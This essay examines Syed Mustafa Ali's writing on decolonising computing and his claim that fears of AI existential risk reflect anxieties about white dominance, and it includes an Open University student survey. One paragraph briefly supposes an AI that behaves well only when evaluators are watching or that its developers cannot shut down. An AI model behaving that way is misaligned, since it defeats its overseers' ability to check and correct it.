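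In June 2022 the researchers invited 3,695 students on 17 modules whose chairs had agreed to take part. Of these, 399 completed the survey and 394 allowed the team to use their answers, which is roughly one in ten. About 86% of them were white and 79% male, much like the school's students as a whole. Two members of the team coded the written answers to three questions about decolonising:

| Question | Answers | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
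|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does decolonising mean to you? | 267 | 65.9% | 16.1% | 18.0% |
| What does it mean to decolonise the computing curriculum? | 251 | 57.8% | 18.7% | 23.5% |
| How can we start to decolonise computing at the OU? | 243 | 46.1% | 22.6% | 31.3% |

The "positive" category was broad enough to include students who defined the word sympathetically, with answers about "accurate history" or "new ways of thinking", without endorsing any change to a module. Students also became less sympathetic as the questions got more practical. Those with strong opinions on either side may be over-represented, since students chose whether to respond.

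Just over half of the students agreed that their present curriculum featured people from diverse backgrounds, but only 24% agreed that it raised critical questions about power or privilege. Non-white students agreed with the second statement more than white students did, which would be surprising if they felt the omission most strongly.

In the negative answers, one student objected that this was "a computing course not critical race theory", and another wrote that there "isn't anything there to be decolonised". Ali had raised this doubt himself in 2016 and returned to it in a talk in May 2023. He replied that computing may now be the main means by which coloniality continues. He allowed that the connection might be an accident of history, in which case people could in principle undo it.

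That answers a student who thinks colonialism is over, but it may not satisfy one who asks what is colonial about a loop in Java. Ali responded that code is a small part of computing, which also includes minerals, labour, standards and regulation. He added that standards and algorithms may themselves have colonial assumptions built into them, but gave no example. Tompkins, Feliciello and Singh came closer to an answer in their 2024 talk. They cited research on race in the emoji of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, and the case of workers in Nairobi who reviewed violent and abusive material for OpenAI for between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. These examples are specific enough to debate, though a sceptic could attribute the wages to ordinary economics.

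Their talk also repeated Ali's two demands. Other educators have shown interest. Catarina Carvalho interviewed him for a podcast about universities, and the notes to *Decolonising Computing, Part 1*, from Diversifying and Decolonising the University, recommend his 2014 and 2016 papers. In 2022 the Quality Assurance Agency, which publishes guidance on what British degrees should cover, suggested that computing courses might address "hierarchies of colonial value".

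Ali has become less hopeful. In 2020 he explained that the question mark in the title of his talk, "Decolonising Computing?", stood for "a certain ambivalence, possibly agnosticism" about whether anyone could do it. He argued that better data would not be enough. If a company adds more Black faces to a face-recognition system's training data, the system may make fewer mistakes, but it will also give police who use it mainly in Black neighbourhoods a better surveillance tool. He wanted people to consider not using such systems at all.

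By 2023 Ali spoke of his "increasing pessimism". He told educators that work on equality, diversity and inclusion was necessary but insufficient, and asked whether anyone could be committed to decolonisation without opposing capitalism. He called for serious thought about redistributing wealth, land and technology, and for a qualified "de-computerisation". A university syllabus can contribute only a little to these changes. Tompkins, Herman and Ramage point out that the Open University fixes its teaching materials for years at a time and that outside bodies such as the British Computer Society accredit its courses, so even the syllabus will change slowly.

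## With whom has he worked, and what does he say about AI?

Ali's largest collaboration on AI was with historians, on the seminar "Histories of AI: A Genealogy of Power", which the University of Cambridge hosted from May 2020 to December 2021. He organised it with Stephanie Dick of Simon Fraser University, Matthew Jones of Princeton, and Sarah Dillon, Jonnie Penn and Richard Staley of Cambridge. The Andrew W. Mellon Foundation, an American funder of the humanities, paid for it.

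The organisers thought historians had neglected AI and left its past to retired AI researchers. The usual story starts in 1956, at the Dartmouth College summer workshop that gave the field its name. The seminar looked further back and asked whom these technologies had served. It had four themes: the hidden labour of people who label data or mine minerals, how AI systems shape users' behaviour, the gap between what sellers promise and what systems do, and definitions of intelligence that discount some people's knowledge. The University of Cambridge's *Histories of Artificial Intelligence* site lists fourteen fellows and award winners, three of whom later wrote for the special issue that came out of the seminar.

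The six organisers edited that issue, *Histories of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), for the journal BJHS Themes. In their opening article, *An introduction to the history of AI*, Ali, Dick and colleagues argue that AI belongs less to an "Information Age" that began in the 1950s than to a "Management Age" that began in the 1500s, around the time the verb "manage" entered English. They concede that the main technical approaches have little in common on the surface. Early programs reasoned by rules of thumb, expert systems stored human knowledge as if–then rules, and machine learning finds patterns in data. But they think all three continue older efforts by states, armies and firms to sort and direct people.

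The fourteen articles they introduce are more specific. Bruno Moreschi found that pictures of fish in a large image database often show a trophy in white hands, so a system trained on them learns about fishing as a hobby but little about fishing as work. Ekaterina Babintseva and Olessia Kirtchik studied Soviet researchers, whose official philosophy ruled out strong claims about machines with human intelligence. In the 1970s the Soviet Union classed some work as AI that Americans called human–computer interaction. These cases show how much the label depends on time and place. The "Management Age" explains less, because it covers five centuries and doesn't account for why people began to build learning machines in the 1950s. The introduction also calls ChatGPT's output "pastiche", a common view in 2023 but a poor description of what models can do now.

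### Where he publishes

Ali wrote most of his essays on AI alone. The main exception is a 2024 handbook chapter on AI ethics, which has nine authors. His profile does not list co-authors, so he appears to collaborate less than he does.

He rarely publishes where AI researchers would see his work. His articles on AI have appeared in Zygon, a journal of religion and science, in Religions, in the Belgrade journal Philosophy and Society, and in ReOrient, a journal of critical Muslim studies. That field examines how the West has defined Islam and Muslims. He tried out several of the arguments at information studies meetings or at critical Muslim studies conferences in Leeds. He has also written chapters for edited books on transhumanism, the information society and AI ethics. For the 2021 national assessment of British university research, the Open University entered *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential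 Risk"* (2019) under Theology and Religious Studies.

### "White Crisis" and "existential risk"

That article is his fullest statement about AI. It began as a talk at a symposium on AI and apocalypticism in Bedford in April 2018, and it criticizes the work of Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. Geraci calls a genre of popular science "Apocalyptic AI". In it, AI and robotics researchers promise that intelligent machines will create a paradise, and that people will eventually have to upload their minds into machines to survive. Geraci thinks these promises are almost identical to those of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He also co-wrote the introduction to the published symposium, which includes Ali's critique.

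Ali accepts the comparison with religion but objects that Geraci leaves out race. He found only two references to race in the Geraci works he consulted. He also asks whom "our" includes in Geraci's phrase "our traditionally religious concerns".

Ali uses "White Crisis" to mean a situation in which non-white people increasingly contest white dominance and white people feel anxious and threatened as a result. He counts Donald Trump's election in 2016, Brexit and the rise of the far right as one response to the latest such crisis. Earlier alarms include Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920). Ali takes the idea from the geographer Alastair Bonnett, who noticed that British writers were most openly white supremacist in the same period that they described the white race as in grave danger. Bonnett also traced the crisis to a threat from within, the white "masses". Ali acknowledges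 this in a note but builds his argument on the threat from outside.

"Existential risk" usually means a danger that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Ali uses it more loosely, for end-of-the-world scenarios involving nuclear war, biotechnology, climate change or AI. By "the world" he means the colonial order he dates from 1492. He suggests that people who fear the end of the world may be responding, at least in part, to the possible end of that order.

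In Christian tradition, the expectation of catastrophe often goes with the expectation of an earthly paradise after it. He compares this to the way White Crisis goes with white supremacy, as Bonnett's observation suggests. People also talk about AI in terms of both catastrophe and paradise, saying that it may destroy us or that it may bring superintelligence and abundance.

A process that Ali calls "algorithmic racism" connects the two pairs. He uses "algorithm" as a metaphor for a procedure repeated on new material, though the phrase usually refers to biased software. Europeans first divided Christians from heathens, and later divided humans, meaning themselves, from people they considered subhuman. Ali argues that as the people considered subhuman win recognition as human, a new division replaces the old one. It separates ordinary humans from "transhumans", people enhanced by technology,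 and keeps the distance between white people and everyone else the same.

Ali traces the religious side of this history to the Crusades, which began in 1095. The abbot Joachim of Fiore (c. 1135–1202) divided history into three ages and saw Saladin, the Muslim leader who retook Jerusalem, as an Antichrist figure. Columbus held similar views and hoped to free Jerusalem from Muslim rule. Some modern writers see Joachim's last age, that of the Holy Spirit, as a source of the idea of an information age. Ali concludes from this history that Apocalyptic AI, and the talk of existential risk that goes with it, may be a strategy for keeping white people dominant, though "possibly one that is merely rhetorical".

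The historical links get weaker as they approach the present. Columbus's interest in prophecy is well documented, but Ali connects Joachim, a medieval abbot, to computer scientists mainly by resemblance. A secular person can divide history into stages without having got the idea from Joachim.

As further evidence, he says that the Apocalyptic AI community is overwhelmingly white, male and Western, and mentions a 2017 feature in the British edition of Wired, "Earth's Guardians", whose photograph showed six white Europeans. In *Muslim, Not Supermuslim* (2024), he gives figures for transhumanists, who partly overlap with this community. In a 2013 survey, 85.4% of them described themselves as white, 3.3% as Asian and 1.0% as black. In 2017, 82% of the faculty speakers at Singularity University, a transhumanist organisation, were identifiably white.

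These numbers show that the movement was mostly white, but not that its members were worried about losing their position. Ali would need evidence about motives to show this, such as a researcher's private letters connecting the fear of machines with a fear of immigration, and he offers none. The cultural theorist David Golumbia, whom Ali cites in a later essay, came closer when he linked belief in artificial general intelligence to theories of IQ and to the alt-right. But Ali wants his argument to cover the liberal mainstream as well, where such links are harder to find.

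He is also reluctant to treat exceptions as evidence against his theory. He calls transhumanists in India, for example, "the exception that proves the rule" and compares their ideas to regional dialects of a white language. If both white and Indian transhumanists count as evidence for the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it.

Ali qualifies the claim by saying that White Crisis contributes to transhumanism and gives it urgency, but is not its only cause. This weaker claim is more plausible, but it would hold even if the contribution were very small.

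### Does it matter who is worried?

Even if Ali is right about where the fear of AI came from and whose interests it serves, the fear could still be justified. Rejecting a belief because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, and the origin of the fear plays no part in most arguments about AI risk. Those arguments concern questions such as whether a system that learned to please its evaluators will behave the same way when nobody is checking, or whether its developers could shut it down. Researchers can investigate these questions by experiment, and the results do not depend on who fears AI or why. If such a system did escape control, it would presumably endanger people in Lagos as much as people in London.

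Most of Ali's thesis can be true even if this reply is right. Governments have used real epidemics as pretexts for curfews, and powerful people could likewise use a real danger from AI to stay powerful. On that reading, his argument is about who gets to speak for humanity and how they use that role, and AI safety researchers could accept it without giving up their concerns.

But near the end of the article Ali goes further, writing that the way to think about whether Apocalyptic AI is possible or plausible is political, "not philosophical, theological, or scientific". This does conflict with the reply, because it uses political analysis to settle a technical question. He gives no separate argument for this claim, and the rest of the article does not depend on it.

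A group's make-up can still be relevant to its reliability. Agreement among a hundred people with similar backgrounds is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred with different backgrounds, because the first group is more likely to share blind spots. This is a reason to bring in other people and recheck the arguments, but not to assume the arguments will fail.

Ali also disagrees with some people who dismiss the risk. The rhetorician Dale Carrico and the philosopher Luciano Floridi regard Apocalyptic AI as a distraction from more pressing problems. Ali sympathises but faults them for treating the world order as capitalist without giving race enough weight. He suggests that the greater threat may come from smart technologies that gradually enhance some people and not others.

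Critics have paid more attention to a related argument. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal argued that people mostly portray intelligent machines as white, citing humanoid robots, chatbots, stock images and film. One of their explanations is that the makers of these things work in mostly white surroundings. *The White of the AI* (2021), a hostile response in Quillette, objected that AI is in essence the automation of mathematics and logic, not oppression. That misses Cave and Dihal's point, since a claim about how films portray robots can be true whatever AI is in essence. The objection applies better to what Ali wrote three years later.

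### AI in the place of God

In 2019 Ali treated talk about AI as a possible strategy of white dominance. In *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024), he identifies AI itself with that dominance. He starts from Yarden Katz's argument that AI is a tool of white supremacy and, like whiteness, an ideology that changes to suit its circumstances. Ali, who reviewed Katz's book in 2022, proposes instead that AI may be "an adaptation of whiteness itself". He also rejects Dan McQuillan's description of AI as a supercharged bureaucracy because he thinks it leaves out the question of who holds ultimate power.

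He discusses that question using the ideas of the German jurist Carl Schmitt, a member of the Nazi party. Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever can suspend the law, and held that modern ideas about the state are religious ideas in secular form, with the all-powerful God becoming the all-powerful lawgiver. Ali calls this position above the law the "God-spot". Following the literary scholar Jared Hickman, he argues that white people put themselves in God's place at the top of a hierarchy of beings, so colonialism did not replace religion with race. If whiteness is now turning into advanced technology, as he claimed in 2019, then in the form of AI it is trying to occupy the God-spot.

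As an example of power above the law, Ali says the United States and China have blocked the attempt at the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. But China fits poorly with a theory in which whiteness holds the highest place. Ali could answer that China has joined an order that white people built, but he would then need to explain what makes that order white once others help to run it.

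The essay also contains a simpler idea that doesn't depend on this theory. Ali suggests that machine learning is apocalyptic in the sense of the word's Greek root, which means uncovering. A system that learns from records of an unequal society reproduces the inequality, which makes it visible to anyone who examines the results. Many computer scientists who study bias would agree.

Ali ends with the Butlerian Jihad, a war against thinking machines in the backstory to Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. He writes that the "wretched of the earth" answer the machine's crusades with "jihād". The Arabic word means struggle and covers moral effort as well as war. Ali does not say which he means, or what resistance would involve for someone whose employer has just installed an AI system.

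### Transhumanism and AI ethics

"Transhumanism and/as Whiteness" (2020), which Ali first presented at a workshop in Gothenburg in 2017, applies the argument about the moving line to transhumanism itself. *Muslim, Not Supermuslim* applies it to Roy Jackson's book *Muslim and Supermuslim* (2020). Jackson wants Muslims to help shape the transhumanist future. He proposes principles for a Muslim Transhumanist Association and draws more on Islamic philosophy, mysticism and poetry than on the Qur'an and religious law.

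Ali replies that this would absorb Islam into a project that others control. When Jackson writes "we want Islam to be taken seriously", Ali asks by whom, if not by transhumanists. He also raises objections that don't depend on a theory of race. Jackson defines transhumanism by endless self-transcendence and a "god-like" character, and Ali points out that this could just as well describe Sufism. Jackson compares the poet and philosopher Muhammad Iqbal to Nietzsche, but Iqbal also drew on Bergson and Whitehead, and scholars disagree about whether Nietzsche's Overman has anything to do with transhumanism. These objections are among the most convincing in Ali's writing on the subject, because Jackson would have to answer them even if he rejected everything Ali says about whiteness.

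The next year, *Beyond Muslim Concerns About Transhumanism* (Ghandour, 2025) made a Muslim case for the other side, arguing that defeating disease, enhancing human abilities and even seeking immortality are not fundamentally incompatible with Islam. Ali Ghandour, who works at the University of Hamburg's Institute for Islamic Theology, lists Ali's article in his references and sets out to challenge Muslim scepticism in general. The two disagree partly because Ghandour asks whether the goals are permissible, whereas Ali asks who is in charge of the project, and a goal may be permissible even if the people pursuing it are not to be trusted.

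The chapter on AI ethics is less theological. In *The (Un)bearable Whiteness of AI Ethics*, Ali, Paragi and seven colleagues (2024) argue that the field has helped powerful institutions by asking how to build a system well instead of whether to build it, and for whose benefit. Ali had made a similar point about face recognition in 2020. He and his colleagues also doubt that "bottom-up" alternatives, which draw on many cultures' values, will change much while the same institutions set the terms.

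This is a fair criticism of much corporate ethics, but it is less fair to the field as a whole. Some of the field's best-known campaigns are about whether to build something at all, including the campaign against autonomous weapons that Ali discusses elsewhere. He may also be able to raise the neglected question with students in the module on AI ethics that he is helping to write.

Other scholars have begun to cite this work. The clearest example is *Artificial Intelligence as Socio Historical Formation*, a paper from Birzeit University in the West Bank, which cites the 2023 introduction to the joint history when discussing how to define AI.

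### Work since 2025

Ali returned to *Dune* in *A Butlerian Hauntology* (2025), published in ReOrient. He traces the history of the Butlerian Jihad and considers whether the idea could motivate an Islamic response to AI. "Hauntology" is Jacques Derrida's word for the way the past persists in the present like a ghost. The choice is surprising because Ali had objected to postcolonial theorists' reliance on Derrida.

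He has also continued to write about the internet. "Internet Decolonized: A Methodologically Dystopian Perspective" (2026) is a book chapter that follows one from 2018 on decolonising internet governance. Its subtitle matches the pessimism of his 2023 talk to educators.

Ali also speaks to Muslim audiences outside universities. In 2023 he gave a talk called "A Muslim's Guide to AI". In August 2025 he gave another, "How (not) to think about Islam and AI", online to a science and technology festival in Kerala. About 200 people who work in technology attended in person. The Students Islamic Organization, which he had addressed in Calicut years earlier, ran the festival.

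In 2026 he gave two invited lectures at Cambridge on Pax Silica, an initiative the US State Department launched in December 2025. It aims to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to computer chips, among countries the United States considers trusted partners. The name recalls the Pax Romana, the peace Rome kept within its empire. The initiative is a more concrete subject for Ali than medieval prophecy, because governments have to name the countries they let in, and anyone can check which former colonies supply the minerals and which countries make the chips.

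Ali has returned to questions he left two decades earlier because of language models. On his profile, he lists his former research interests, including emergence, models of consciousness and the nature of artefacts, and writes that he is "being forced to re-engage with some of them". He wants to use them in a critical study of language models as social as well as technical systems, but his list of publications does not yet include such a study.
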